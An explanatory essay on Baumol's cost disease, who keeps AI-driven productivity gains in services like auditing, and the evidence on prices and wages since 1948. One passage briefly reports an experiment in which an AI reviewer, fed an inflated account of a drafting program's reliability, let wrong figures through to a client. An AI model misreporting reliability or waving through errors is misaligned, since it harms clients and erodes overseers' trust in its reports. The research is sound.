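# Who gains when services become more productive: Baumol's cost disease and automation

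## Productivity, prices, wages and the parties who can gain

The cost disease, or Baumol effect, is the rise in a service's relative cost when its productivity lags behind the rest of the economy but its wages keep pace. The American economist William Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, gave teaching and live music as leading examples: an hour's class takes an hour of a teacher's time and a quintet needs five players, while factories produce more goods per hour every decade. The theory is now a standard explanation of why tuition and hospital care become more expensive while televisions become cheaper. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this pattern because programs can now do part of the work of teachers, doctors, auditors and lawyers, and if that makes their services cheaper to produce, someone will receive the saving.

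Suppose an accounting firm used to spend 100 hours on a small company's yearly audit and now spends 50, because a program drafts most of the workpapers, the documents in which auditors record what they checked. The client gets the same audit, but the gain could go to different parties. The client may pay a lower fee, the firm's partners may keep the fee unchanged and earn more, the staff may win a raise, or the software company may charge enough for the program to take the whole gain. The same is true when a tutor prepares lessons in half the time or a clinic treats a patient in half the time. Firms already bargain over these gains. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), citing unnamed people, reports that KPMG, one of the world's largest audit firms, won a lower fee from its own auditor by arguing that AI would make the work cheaper. TechSpot's *KPMG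 asked its own auditor for a discount, citing AI "efficiencies"* reports that the fee fell from $416,000 to $357,000.

### Output per hour and unit cost

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Cutting the time for an audit from 100 hours to 50 doubles labour productivity, because 1,000 hours then yield twenty audits instead of ten. This ratio does not distinguish between the causes of a rise. *Industry Productivity Measures*, a handbook page of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), lists among the possible causes better technology, more skilled workers, better management, economies of scale, and larger purchases of equipment and outside services. A firm that rents a program to replace some staff hours has swapped one expense for another, so its labour productivity rises faster than its overall efficiency.

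Unit cost is the cost of producing one unit, here one audit. Suppose staff cost the firm $60 an hour and other expenses come to $1,000 per audit. The old unit cost was $7,000, including $6,000 for staff. With the program it is $4,500: $3,000 for staff, $1,000 for other expenses and, say, $500 for the licence. Hours fell by half and unit cost by 36 per cent. As BLS explains, the labour part of unit cost rises when hourly pay grows faster than productivity and falls when productivity grows faster. If the auditors' pay doubled to $120 an hour, the staff cost of an audit would return to $6,000.

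The assumption that AI halves the time a job takes is bold for most work so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international panel of experts, finds that AI usually raises productivity by 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. A 30 per cent rise in output per hour shortens a job by only 23 per cent. Newer models have since surpassed those used in the experiments and have far greater raw speed. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of test tasks built from audit workpapers, AI agents typically finished in seven to twelve minutes, compared with an estimated two to twelve hours for human auditors.

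Those estimates leave out review by senior staff and the correction of mistakes, which could cancel much of the saving. The same benchmark gave ten models 45 completed workpapers to check and correct. The model that improved them most, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the share that met the strict pass mark from 29 to 62 per cent, so more than a third still fell short. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) also argues that any figure for time saved has to include the time spent on checking and the cost of errors that checking would have caught. In its experiment, an AI reviewer that received an inflated account of the drafting program's reliability saved minutes but let wrong figures through to the client. A timesheet would record the time saved but not the client's loss.

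### Prices, pay and surplus

A relative price is the price of one thing measured in units of another. A music lesson at $60 costs as much as two shirts at $30. If better machines lower the price of a shirt to $20, the lesson costs as much as three shirts, although the teacher has changed nothing and still charges $60.

The real wage is pay measured by what it can buy. When pay rises by 5 per cent and prices rise by 3, the real wage rises by about 2 per cent. Each household's gain depends on what it buys. After shirt-making machines improve, someone earning $30 an hour can buy one and a half shirts with an hour's pay instead of one, but still has to work two hours to pay for a music lesson.

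Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price changes by one per cent. If a tutor raises fees by 10 per cent and loses 3 per cent of the pupils, the elasticity is 0.3 (economists usually drop the minus sign). Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is below 1. Baumol thought demand for higher education was inelastic, since families kept paying higher fees for a degree that attractive jobs required, whereas handmade pottery and glass had become luxuries with a tiny market. Elasticity also affects how much work employees have. A firm that needs half the hours per audit must sell twice as many audits to keep its staff equally busy, but a company that buys one audit a year because the law requires it will not buy two because the fee has dropped.

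Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. If the client would have paid up to $10,000 for the audit and the fee is $8,000, the consumer surplus is $2,000. Producer surplus is what sellers receive beyond the least they would have accepted. With a unit cost of $7,000, the firm's producer surplus is $1,000. The total is $3,000, and as long as the client still buys, changing the fee changes only how that total is split. When the program cuts unit cost to $4,500, the total grows by $2,500 to $5,500, and the parties can bargain over the increase.

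Producer surplus overstates profit when a firm has fixed costs, which stay the same however much it produces. In an example from CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, a car maker sells 32 cars at $27,200 each, and each costs $14,400 to make. Its producer surplus is $409,600, but its profit is $329,600 because it also has $80,000 of fixed costs. Producer surplus would likewise overstate the profit of an audit firm that spends heavily on building and testing a program before it saves any hours. Consumer surplus, added up over all buyers, is a poor measure of how much better off people are, because a saving of $100 means more to a poor family than to a rich one.

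### Automation and tools that speed a worker up

Automation is when a machine or program takes over a task that a worker did. Some tools instead make workers faster at tasks they still do themselves. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the difference with electrical cabling. An electrician who swaps a hand-held wire stripper for an electric one installs more cable per hour but does the same job as before. A robot that installs the cable on its own does the electrician's job. Both raise output per hour, and both can make wiring cheaper for the customer. The robot also shifts income from labour to the owners of machines and makes the electrician's training in cabling much less valuable.

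A faster tool does not guarantee better pay. If electricians complete 50 per cent more installations but the price of an installation halves, they bring in a quarter less money. Whether revenue falls in this way depends largely on the elasticity of demand.

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that most real technologies mix the two, and add that it matters which task the machine takes over. They count the word processor as automation, but Hollywood screenwriters welcomed it because it saved them typing and left them the storytelling. AI threatens to lower the price of the storytelling skill that studios pay writers for, and protection against it was an issue in the 2023 writers' strike. By the same reasoning, a program that types up an auditor's notes and one that assesses whether a client's figures are plausible may save the same number of hours but affect the auditor's salary very differently.

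The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) sorts samples of how people use Anthropic's Claude models into automation, mostly handing over a whole task, and augmentation, such as refining a draft with the program or learning from it. Among businesses and developers who connect Claude to their own software, 77 per cent of the records showed automation and 12 per cent augmentation. In conversations on the public chat service, the split was nearly even. These figures do not show whether workers had been doing the tasks before.

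Automation can also replace all the labour in a task while saving only a little of its cost. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model AI as a widening of the range of tasks that capital (machines and software) can perform, and assume that each newly automated task at first saves 20 per cent of its cost. The other 80 per cent is still paid, but to whoever provides the machine instead of to the worker.

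### Who can receive the gain

A service involves more parties than its buyer and seller. The table shows what would have to happen for one party to receive all of the $2,500 that the program saves on each audit.

| Party | How the whole $2,500 would reach it |
|---|---|
| Buyers | The fee falls from $8,000 to $5,500 |
| The service's own workers | Staff pay rises from $60 to $110 an hour over the 50 hours that remain |
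| Owners | The fee stays at $8,000 and profit per audit rises |
| Suppliers of the technology | The licence costs $3,000 per audit instead of $500 |
| Insurers or taxpayers | The fee falls, and a third party was paying it |
| Workers elsewhere | No direct route; they gain or lose through the prices they pay and the wages that other employers offer |

Real outcomes are mixtures of these cases. Pass-through is the fraction of a change in unit cost that appears in the price. Insurers and taxpayers have their own row because, in much of medicine and education, the person who receives the service does not pay for it. A patient with a flat $20 charge per visit still pays $20 when the visit becomes cheaper to provide. The insurer gains, and may or may not lower its premiums. In most of the European countries that Bastani and colleagues study, taxes fund health care and schooling, so savings there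 could lead to lower taxes, a smaller deficit or more treatment.

Workers elsewhere benefit if the things they buy become cheaper, but they may also face competition from auditors who have lost their jobs and want other office work. One person can appear in several rows. For example, a nurse is an employee, a patient, a taxpayer and perhaps, through a pension fund, a part-owner of the software company.

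Economists have a bookkeeping method for this division, surplus accounting, which a French research centre, CERC, applied to large state-owned companies in the decades after the war. The method starts from the fact that the money an industry takes in equals the money it pays out, with profit counted as a payment to the owners. If p and y are the prices and quantities of what the industry sells, and w and x the prices and quantities of everything it uses, then between two dates

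Σ p·Δy − Σ w·Δx = −Σ y·Δp + Σ x·Δw

where Δ means "change in", all prices are net of general inflation, the left side uses the prices of the earlier date and the right side the quantities of the later one. The left side is the productivity gain: growth in output beyond growth in inputs. The right side divides it. Customers receive a share when output prices fall, and workers, suppliers and owners receive one when their pay, prices or profits rise. The two sides must balance, so one party can receive more than the entire productivity gain only if another party loses.

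Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah (2014), in *Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries*, applied the method to 63 American industries between 1987 and 2011. Employees received 51 per cent of the accumulated surplus, owners 38 per cent through higher profitability, and suppliers of materials and purchased services 11.5 per cent. High earners received nearly all of the employees' share. Customers lost on balance because prices to final buyers rose faster than general inflation. Makers of equipment and buildings also lost, because their prices fell. The journal version (Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah, 2017) adds a year of data and hardly changes the shares. The method identifies who gained while productivity was rising, but it cannot establish that productivity was the cause, since a price may also fall because imports got cheaper or rise because competitors merged.

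### Two separate questions

Discussions of the cost disease often merge two questions. The first, Baumol's, is how productivity gains in one part of the economy change prices and pay in another. In Baumol's illustration, wages and output per hour in the progressive sector, where productivity climbs steadily, both rise by 2 per cent a year, so costs there stay flat. In a service whose output per hour never changes, a matching 2 per cent raise adds 2 per cent to costs every year, which doubles them in about 35 years. The second question is which of the parties in the table keeps the gain when output per hour rises inside a service.

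A price series alone doesn't show who gained from higher productivity, because prices also reflect wage growth. If wages across the economy rise by 2 per cent a year for ten years, the audit firm's staff costs go from $60 to about $73 an hour. An audit then costs about $8,300 to produce without the AI program and about $5,200 with it. If the fee is still $8,000, a client who remembers the old fee sees no benefit from AI. But the firm would have had to charge more without the program, so the client has gained a little, and the owners have gained much more. A flat or rising price therefore doesn't prove that a service failed to become more productive, and a rising price doesn't prove that the sellers are keeping the savings.

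In the industry-level results of Boussemart and colleagues, customers gained through lower prices and firms through higher profits where productivity grew fast, while customers paid markedly more where it grew slowly or fell. Employees' pay had no connection with the productivity gains of their own industry. This is roughly what we would expect if wages follow the economy as a whole, as Baumol assumed, and it suggests that a service's own workers have seldom kept its gains. The data end in 2011, well before AI could do tasks such as drafting workpapers.

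Productivity gains inside and outside a service can also occur at the same time and push its relative price in opposite directions. In Bastani and colleagues' model, AI takes over tasks in both private industry and public services such as schools and hospitals, and wages rise everywhere. Because public services use more labour per unit of output, the wage increase raises their costs more, and they become more expensive relative to other things even when automation advances equally in both sectors.

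## Baumol's argument, premise by premise

The cost disease began as an explanation of why orchestras and theatres never had enough money. John D. Rockefeller III and August Heckscher, director of the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, wanted the United States to do more for the arts. In a reminiscence on the economics site VoxEU, Baumol described a plan for a panel of business people and an economic study, which he wrote with William Bowen, a fellow economist at Princeton.

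Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, traced the shortage of money to the technology of live performance. Output per hour in the American economy had risen by about 2 per cent a year for half a century. A car maker could cover some or all of its wage increases by making more cars per hour, but an orchestra could not, because "the end product is the labor of the performer". In a famous passage, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they note that an actor playing Richard II needs about as many minutes to tell sad stories of the death of kings as one did at the Globe in Shakespeare's day, and that a 45-minute Schubert quartet still takes three hours of work, 45 minutes from each player.

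In the 1967 paper, Baumol extended the argument to teaching, hospitals, policing and shops, and turned it into a small model with four premises. Baumol called only one of them essential, although the conclusion also depends heavily on a second.

### Labour as an instrument and labour as the product

The essential premise is that activities fall into two groups because of their technology. In one group, inventions, new equipment and larger scale keep raising output per hour. In the other, output per hour rises only now and then. Baumol claimed that an activity's group depends on what labour does in it, not on historical accident. He was saying more than that industries can be ranked by productivity growth and divided at some point, which is always possible.

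In manufacturing, labour is a means of making the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of work went into it, and will not mind if the maker uses 10 per cent fewer, provided the price and quality stay the same. Manufacturers can therefore cut hours year after year. In teaching, labour is close to being the product itself. People judge a class partly by how many pupils share the teacher, so a larger class looks to them like a worse lesson. Baumol thought that primary classes of 50 and college lectures for 2,000 would still worry people, despite teaching machines and closed-circuit television. Live music is the extreme case. A half-hour horn quintet takes its five players a total of two and a half hours of work, and an audience would object if only four of them played or if they played at double speed.

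Baumol regarded this as a difference of degree. Even teaching can gain, since a jet saves hours for a New York professor lecturing in California. Shops had gained from self-service, supermarkets and pre-wrapped goods, yet Baumol still classed retailing as stagnant because he thought that, as a service, it could not keep improving without end. The premise is weak here because it offers no test for when sporadic improvements have become steady. The dividing line also depends on what buyers accept as the same product. A lecture for 2,000 students was feasible in 1967, but Baumol ruled it out because people would think it a poor lesson, and people can change their minds about that without any change in technology.

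### The price of a lesson

The other three premises simplify the arithmetic. Baumol ignored all costs except labour. He assumed that hourly wages in the two groups move together, and set them equal for convenience. He also assumed that money wages rise as fast as output per hour in the progressive sector, because unions notice when their members produce more and ask for more pay.

Call the stagnant sector 1 and the progressive sector 2. Let L₁ and L₂ be the hours worked in each, a and b the output per hour at the start, r the yearly growth of output per hour in the progressive sector, t the number of years and W the starting wage. Then

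Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ

wage in year t = Weʳᵗ

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the quantities produced and eʳᵗ is the factor by which something grows in t years at the steady rate r. Unit cost is the wage bill divided by output:

C₁ = Weʳᵗ·L₁ / aL₁ = Weʳᵗ/a

C₂ = Weʳᵗ·L₂ / bL₂eʳᵗ = W/b

Baumol's Proposition 1 is that the unit cost of the stagnant service rises without limit, while that of goods stays constant. Dividing the first cost by the second gives C₁/C₂ = (b/a)eʳᵗ. The wage cancels out, so the relative cost rises at the rate r whatever happens to money wages, as long as both sectors pay the same wage.

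Suppose everyone earns $30 an hour, a teacher gives one music lesson in an hour and a factory worker makes two shirts. A lesson costs $30 and a shirt $15. Output per hour in the factory grows by 2 per cent a year, while a lesson still takes an hour. After 35 years the factory worker makes four shirts an hour and earns $60, so a shirt still costs $15. The teacher also earns $60, so a lesson now costs $60, the price of four shirts instead of two.

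An hour's wage still buys one lesson, but it now buys four shirts instead of two. People don't have to work longer to pay for a lesson, although it looks much more expensive compared with other goods. If money wages had stayed at $30 an hour, the price of a lesson would have stayed at $30 and the price of a shirt would have fallen to $7.50, so a lesson would still be worth four shirts.

Including other costs slows the rise a little. If $6 of the original $30 went on sheet music and other manufactured goods whose price stayed flat, the lesson would cost $54 after 35 years instead of $60, or 3.6 shirts instead of four.

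The effect becomes very large over longer periods. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok 2019, quoted in Quotables 2019) compares the first performance of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, in 1826, with a performance in 2010. Four players needed 40 minutes in both years, and the relative price of the performance rose 23-fold. That is about 1.7 per cent a year, slightly less than in the lesson example.

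### How much people buy, and what happens to growth

Proposition 1 concerns cost alone. How many lessons people buy depends on demand, and Baumol worked through two cases.

In one, people always divide their spending between lessons and goods in the same proportion. Spending on each equals the wages paid in each, so the ratio of workers, L₁/L₂, also stays at some constant A. The ratio of outputs is then

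Y₁/Y₂ = aA/(beʳᵗ)

which shrinks towards zero. Baumol concluded, as Proposition 2, that the output of stagnant activities tends to decline and perhaps to vanish unless demand for them is highly inelastic. The wording is stronger than the algebra. If the same number of teachers go on giving one lesson an hour, the number of lessons never falls. It only becomes small beside a growing pile of shirts. For lessons to disappear outright, people must spend a falling share of their money on them, as they would if the elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers replace one thing with another when their relative price changes) were above 1.

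In the other case, people keep buying lessons and goods in the same ratio. A government subsidy might bring this about, or a demand for lessons that hardly responds to price or that grows strongly with income. Write K for the fixed quantity (b/a)(Y₁/Y₂), which equals L₁/(L₂eʳᵗ), and L for the whole labour force. Then

L₁ = L·Keʳᵗ/(1 + Keʳᵗ)

L₂ = L/(1 + Keʳᵗ)

As eʳᵗ grows, L₁ approaches L and L₂ approaches zero. Proposition 3 is that the stagnant sector absorbs more and more of the workforce. Proposition 4 follows from it. If total output is a weighted average of lessons and goods, with fixed weights and a constant labour force, its growth rate is

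r/(1 + Keʳᵗ)

which also tends to zero.

The table applies these formulas to 100 workers, with r at 2 per cent. The workers start out evenly divided, so K is 1. One unit of goods is what a factory worker made in an hour at the start.

| Year | Workers giving lessons | Lessons per hour | Units of goods per hour | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 35 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 0.67% |
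| 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0.40% |
| 105 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 0.22% |

Growth falls from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent within 35 years, even though productivity growth in the factories does not slow. Output can never quite double in this economy, because 100 people giving lessons full time would provide only 100 lessons an hour.

Part of the slowdown comes from how growth is measured. In year 35 the workers produce about 67 lessons and 67 units of goods, but they could have stayed evenly divided and produced 50 lessons and 100 units of goods. At that year's prices a lesson is worth two units of goods, so both baskets are worth 200. At the starting prices, which Baumol's index uses, the first basket is worth 133 and the second 150. People who prefer the first basket therefore have lower measured growth without being worse off.

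In a later essay on the information sector, Baumol argued that the ratio of services to goods had stayed roughly steady while services took up more and more labour, as in Proposition 3. Oulton (2001), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, showed that growth must then fade away, as in Proposition 4, only if the stagnant activities sell to final consumers. Many sell to other businesses. Suppose an economy's only final product is cars, and car makers buy audits. If car making becomes 2 per cent more efficient each year and auditing 0.5 per cent, overall growth is 2.05 per cent when audits are worth a tenth of car sales and 2.15 per cent when they are worth three tenths. Moving workers into auditing speeds up growth because its small gains add to the car makers' own. If auditing became less efficient over time, the move would slow growth.

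Valentinyi, Herrendorf and Duernecker challenged the fixed ratio instead. They found that buyers have substitutes for stagnant services, which keeps those services from coming to dominate the economy. Their model, fitted to American data, implies that the shift between sectors will slow future productivity growth by only about half as much as it did in the past.

### Who gains, and who can afford the dearer services

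All workers in Baumol's model gain equally. The teacher still gives one lesson an hour, the same as 35 years earlier, but can buy twice as many shirts. The labour market spreads the gains from factory progress to people who had no part in it.

The model has no owners who earn a profit and no suppliers who charge for technology, and prices follow labour costs, so the whole gain goes to people who work. The model therefore cannot show how the parties to an audit would split a saving.

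Baumol's later work emphasised the hopeful side of the argument. In *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, a lecture to the Office of Health Economics in London, Baumol (1995) argued that waste and greed are not the main causes of the rising real cost of medicine, since every industrial country had faced the problem despite having very different systems. Baumol thought the problem considerably less serious for society than it looks. The introduction to the 2012 book *The Cost Disease*, excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, explains that the productivity growth that makes health care and education relatively expensive also raises the community's purchasing power, so society can always pay for them. Baumol credited the economist Joan Robinson with this point.

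The table shows this. Because wages are equal, the share of spending that goes on lessons equals the share of workers who give them, and it rises from 50 to 80 per cent in 70 years. Over the same period people get 60 per cent more lessons and 60 per cent more goods, though someone who looked only at the spending share might call for cuts. Baumol thought the main danger was the belief that society cannot afford such services, because it leads governments to underfund hospitals and schools that taxpayers could well afford.

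The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease*, a health-policy blog's commentary on the book, notes that the claim depends on people being willing to spend a shrinking share of their income on the things that are getting cheaper. Americans did this with food over the past century. They ate more as calories became cheaper, but their food budgets grew more slowly than their incomes, which left more money for medicine. If people instead wanted ever more shirts, they would have less to spend on lessons.

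A harder objection is that a society may be able to afford services on average while some of its people cannot. In *Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality*, Hartwig and Krämer (2022) accept Baumol's account of rising service prices but reply that incomes have become much more unequal since the 1980s, so people on low incomes may be less and less able to pay for vital services. The lesson example shows how this could happen. Suppose one worker's pay rises by 1 per cent a year while everyone else's, including the teacher's, rises by 2 per cent. After 35 years this worker earns about $42.50 an hour, which buys 42 per cent more shirts than before but only 0.7 of a lesson. Someone on a pension fixed in dollars can still buy as many shirts, but only half as many lessons.

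Baumol recognized this difficulty. His 1967 paper mentions the hardship that higher tuition fees impose on poorer students, and his 1995 lecture warns that rising prices threaten the quality of care that people on middle and lower incomes can afford. The affordability argument does not resolve the difficulty, because a country can be rich enough to pay for everyone's lessons while some of its people cannot pay for their own unless money is transferred to them. The cultural economist Michael Rushton adds, in his essay *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, that a subsidy for child care moves the rising cost from parents to taxpayers without removing it. Parents who stay at home do not escape the cost either, since they give up a wage that also rises every year.

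Inequality can also make services cheap for people with high incomes. In an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, Timothy B. Lee writes that the novelist Agatha Christie had a household income of about £700 a year in 1919 and paid a live-in maid £36, about a twentieth of that income. Christie also hired a nurse for the baby, but considered a car a luxury for the rich. In Baumol's model, everyone earns the same, so a year of another person's work costs a year's pay, and no ordinary household could employ anyone full time.

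### Do wages really move together?

One objection to Baumol's premise about wages is that service workers may be unable or unwilling to move to other industries, in which case their employers need not match pay there. A violinist who has practised for twenty years cannot take a job designing microchips, and a teacher may not want one.

The objection matters because Baumol's argument depends on the wage link as much as on the technology. If teachers' pay rises by 1 per cent a year and factory pay by 2, then after 35 years the lesson costs about 2.8 shirts instead of four, and teachers earn 71 per cent of what factory workers do. If teachers' pay never rises, the lesson still costs two shirts and there is no cost disease, but teachers end up earning half as much as factory workers.

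Baumol answered that every labour market has some mobility in the long run. Wages in one activity can lag for a while, but the gap cannot keep widening unless the activity is dying out. This does not require anyone to switch jobs in mid-career. Rushton describes a balance between the effort of qualifying for a job and the pay and conditions it brings. If pay in one field falls too far behind, fewer people train for it. The economist Peter Albin, reviewing *Performing Arts*, made the same point about musicians. They will not take up professional careers unless their pay keeps up to some extent with wages in general, and without them live performance would decline.

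The theory allows for a permanent gap in pay. Musicians may accept four fifths of a factory wage because they love the work, but as long as both wages grow by 2 per cent a year, the relative price of a concert still doubles in 35 years. Only a gap that keeps growing would weaken the effect, and wage records can show whether one has. The blogger at Slate Star Codex, who reviewed Helland and Tabarrok's book at length, doubts that wages in the relevant sectors have risen as the theory requires. Most economists find the link plausible. In a poll of American economists on Baumol's claim, covered in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, 59 per cent agreed, or 88 per cent when the answers were weighted by the respondents' confidence.

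### Does recorded music count?

Recordings cast doubt on the essential premise, because millions of people can now hear a quartet that played once in a studio. Responding to Rushton's essay, a reader argued that films, television and records are the technological versions of theatre and music. Watching a film may differ from sitting in a theatre, but a car ride also differs from a horse ride, and both are transport. Sherman Dorn, a historian of education, strongly suspects that the cost of classical music per hour of listening fell dramatically between 1940 and 1995 and has plummeted since.

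The dispute is over whether to measure output by the performance or by the number of people who hear it. In the Symphony Orchestra Institute interview *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, Baumol gave the example of a half-hour Haydn symphony for 30 players, which takes 15 hours of work now, as it did in the eighteenth century. That is three minutes of work per listener in a hall with 300 listeners, but 36 seconds with 1,500. Baumol and Bowen had allowed for the size of the hall in their 1965 article, which described the violinist's hourly output as "relatively fixed" in "a standard concert hall" (quoted on the economics blog Naked Keynesianism, 2013). A study of the Royal Shakespeare Company, summarised in Americans for the Arts' *Does Baumol's Disease Exist?*, used programme notes to measure productivity. It found that the disease does affect the performing arts, but that productivity is limited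 more by the size of the auditorium and what people will pay to enter it than by the technology of performing.

A larger hall saves money only once, and when it is full, costs rise with wages again. Cutting the cast also saves money only once. Rushton imagines a theatre that switches to plays for one or two actors. Its costs fall immediately, then start rising again as the actors' pay rises like everyone else's.

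Recording has no such ceiling, and Baumol conceded in 1967 that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance whose productivity had risen spectacularly. But he counted them as new products, and told the Institute that the relief they offer is temporary, since the costs of television and cinema were growing as fast as those of live performance. Programmes still need actors, however cheap transmission becomes. Albin thought the media might even hurt orchestras by competing for their audiences and pushing up the pay of the supporting staff whom both employ. But many performers supplemented their concert income with earnings from broadcasting and recording.

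Dorn's side has the stronger argument about listening to music, which takes far less labour per listener than it did in Beethoven's day. But this does not mean that concert tickets will get cheaper. People who pay to be at a performance, or for a teacher's attention to their own mistakes, are buying something a recording does not provide. Services vary in how much of this they involve. In an interview with the American radio programme Marketplace (2024), the economist Caroline Hoxby said that some parts of education no longer involve much live performance, such as online classes, where one professor can teach thousands. Rushton is more sceptical, noting that people once expected mass online courses to revolutionise universities, but the courses did not.

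### What happens when buyers walk away

If stagnant services keep getting more expensive, people may stop buying them. Workers then have no reason to move into those services as Proposition 3 describes, and the slowdown in Proposition 4 does not follow. Baumol answered that demand differs among stagnant activities, so their outcomes differ too.

Some services keep their customers as their costs rise. Shops do because goods have to reach buyers somehow, and universities do because demand for them grows strongly with income and responds little to price. Helland and Tabarrok find that American college enrolment has kept rising along with the cost. The subtitle of *The Growth of Service Industries*, a collection of economic studies, describes this pattern as a "paradox of exploding costs and persistent demand". In Baumol's framework there is little paradox, since buyers' incomes rise with the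 costs.

Live performance is in a weaker position. Baumol and Bowen's figures showed that as Americans grew richer, they spent a smaller part of each additional dollar on it. Baumol and Bowen also collected more than 29,000 survey replies from audiences at 153 performances. These audiences were well off and very well educated, and 55 per cent of the men had studied beyond a first degree. Only about 3 per cent of the population went to even one such event a year. Theatres may leave the market and live on donations, as private universities and many hospitals already did in the 1960s. Other services depend on taxes, which is why Baumol expected city budgets to keep growing.

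Some activities, such as made-to-measure tailoring, shrink to a luxury trade. Baumol had heard that firms making fine pottery did so mostly for prestige and earned their money from mass production. Large country houses have nearly disappeared because running them takes so much labour that even the wealthy hesitate to buy one.

Amateurs take over other activities. In the interview with the Institute, Baumol said that an orchestra can avoid the disease in the long run only by replacing professionals with amateurs or by steadily cutting the number of players, which can only go so far. Baumol valued amateur music and woodworking as ways to spend free time but thought them poor substitutes for polished professional work, and feared that unbalanced growth would destroy some of the activities that enrich life. Rushton saw something similar in Canada. In the 1970s an ordinary high school could hire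 good professional bands for four or five dances a year with the money teenagers paid at the door, but disc jockeys soon replaced the bands. Cases like this hardly show up in price records, because a service has no price to record once people stop buying it. Long price histories therefore mostly cover services that kept their customers.

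## Prices and wages since 1948, and whether service output is measured correctly

Baumol's model predicts that a stagnant service becomes more expensive, relative to other things, at the rate at which its productivity falls behind. American prices since the Second World War broadly fit this prediction. *Explaining Increases in Higher Education Costs* (Archibald and Feldman, 2006) compares 69 kinds of goods and services in the US national accounts. The table shows nine of them. A figure of 2.00 means the price doubled relative to consumer prices as a whole.

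| Product | Real price in 1995–96 (1949–50 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Legal services | 3.46 |
| Physicians | 2.53 |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | 2.51 |
| Higher education | 2.01 |
| Nursery, elementary and secondary schools | 1.72 |
| Barbers, beauty parlours and health clubs | 1.46 |
| New cars | 0.60 |
| Kitchen and other household appliances | 0.26 |
| Video and audio goods | 0.10 |

The full list has exceptions. Telephone and telegraph prices fell to 0.42, although these are services, and brokerage charges rose to 2.26 despite very fast productivity growth. Showing that productivity is the cause requires comparing each price with productivity in its industry, because a ranking of prices alone cannot show this.

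### Nordhaus's test of 67 industries

The American economist William Nordhaus, in *Baumol's Diseases*, made this comparison for 67 US industries between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus took the growth of each industry's price and the growth of its productivity, and regressed price growth on productivity growth. A regression finds the straight line that best fits a set of points, here one with the form

price growth = α + β × productivity growth

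The estimate of β was about −0.97, so an industry whose productivity grew one percentage point faster had a price that grew about 0.97 points more slowly, on average. Customers therefore received nearly all of the gain. They would have received none of it if β were 0.

If productivity grows by 3 per cent a year in one industry and 1 per cent in another, a β of −0.97 means that the first industry's price grows 1.94 percentage points a year more slowly. After 53 years, its product costs about 36 per cent of what it would have cost had its price kept pace with the other industry's. With a β of −1, the figure would be 35 per cent.

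Nordhaus also tested whether workers earn more when their own industry improves faster. The coefficient for wages was 0.017, so pay in the faster industry of the example would be about 2 per cent higher after 53 years. This supports Baumol's premise that pay in an industry does not depend on that industry's productivity. Nordhaus estimated that innovating firms kept about 4 per cent of the surplus from their innovations, and concluded that at least 95 per cent of productivity growth reached consumers.

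Errors in measuring prices could by themselves produce a β close to −1. Statisticians usually calculate an industry's output growth by subtracting its price growth from its sales growth. If they overstate price growth by one percentage point, they understate output growth, and therefore productivity growth, by the same amount. Industries with such errors would line up along a slope of −1 even if customers had gained nothing. Nordhaus therefore repeated the test using only industries with well-measured output, such as manufacturing, and again found that prices grew more slowly in industries whose productivity grew faster.

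As Baumol expected, stagnant industries took a growing share of spending and slowed overall productivity growth. But their output fell relative to that of other industries, so Americans did not keep buying services and goods in a fixed ratio, the assumption Baumol made in the case where stagnant services absorb the whole workforce.

### What the 95 per cent covers

Nordhaus's result is an average for whole industries over 53 years. An audit firm that halves its hours with a new program may keep its fee unchanged for years, until rivals have similar programs and clients start to bargain. The average mostly reflects what happened after rivals caught up. How much of the saving reaches clients before then depends on competition and demand. An industry average also does not show transfers between firms, since one firm's extra profit may be another's loss.

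The constant α captures changes common to all industries. If every industry had raised its profit margin by the same amount, β would not have changed, so the 95 per cent figure does not measure how the economy's total income was divided between wages and profits. This helps to reconcile Nordhaus with Boussemart and colleagues, who found that employees received half of the productivity gains and customers lost on balance. Boussemart and colleagues measured pay and prices against general inflation, so they counted the economy-wide rise in real wages as a gain for employees. Nordhaus compared industries with one another. In both studies pay hardly depends on the productivity of the worker's own industry, so shirt makers, for example, gain from more productive shirt-making mostly as buyers of shirts.

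"Consumers" here means whoever buys the industry's output, which may be another company. Most of the evidence comes from industries that sell at market prices. Hospitals and universities often have no owners who take profits, and insurers or taxpayers pay many of their bills, so results from industries such as steel or telephones may not apply to them.

### Doctors, teachers and the price of skill

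Helland and Tabarrok ran a similar test on 139 industries, including many services, for the years 1987 to 2016. They measured multifactor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined, not only hours of work. Prices again rose most where productivity grew least. When they sorted the industries into four groups by productivity growth and four by the share of workers with a college education, prices rose most in those with the slowest productivity growth and the highest share of graduates, such as medicine and education.

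In the case studies, most of the extra cost comes from labour. American public spending per school pupil, adjusted for inflation, rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013. Spending on instruction rose from $33,875 to $88,626 per teacher, and nine tenths of spending on instruction is pay and benefits. Most of the remaining increase came from hiring more teachers per pupil. Between 1980 and 2007, spending per pupil doubled but staff per pupil rose by a quarter, so most of the extra money paid for the same amount of labour at a higher price.

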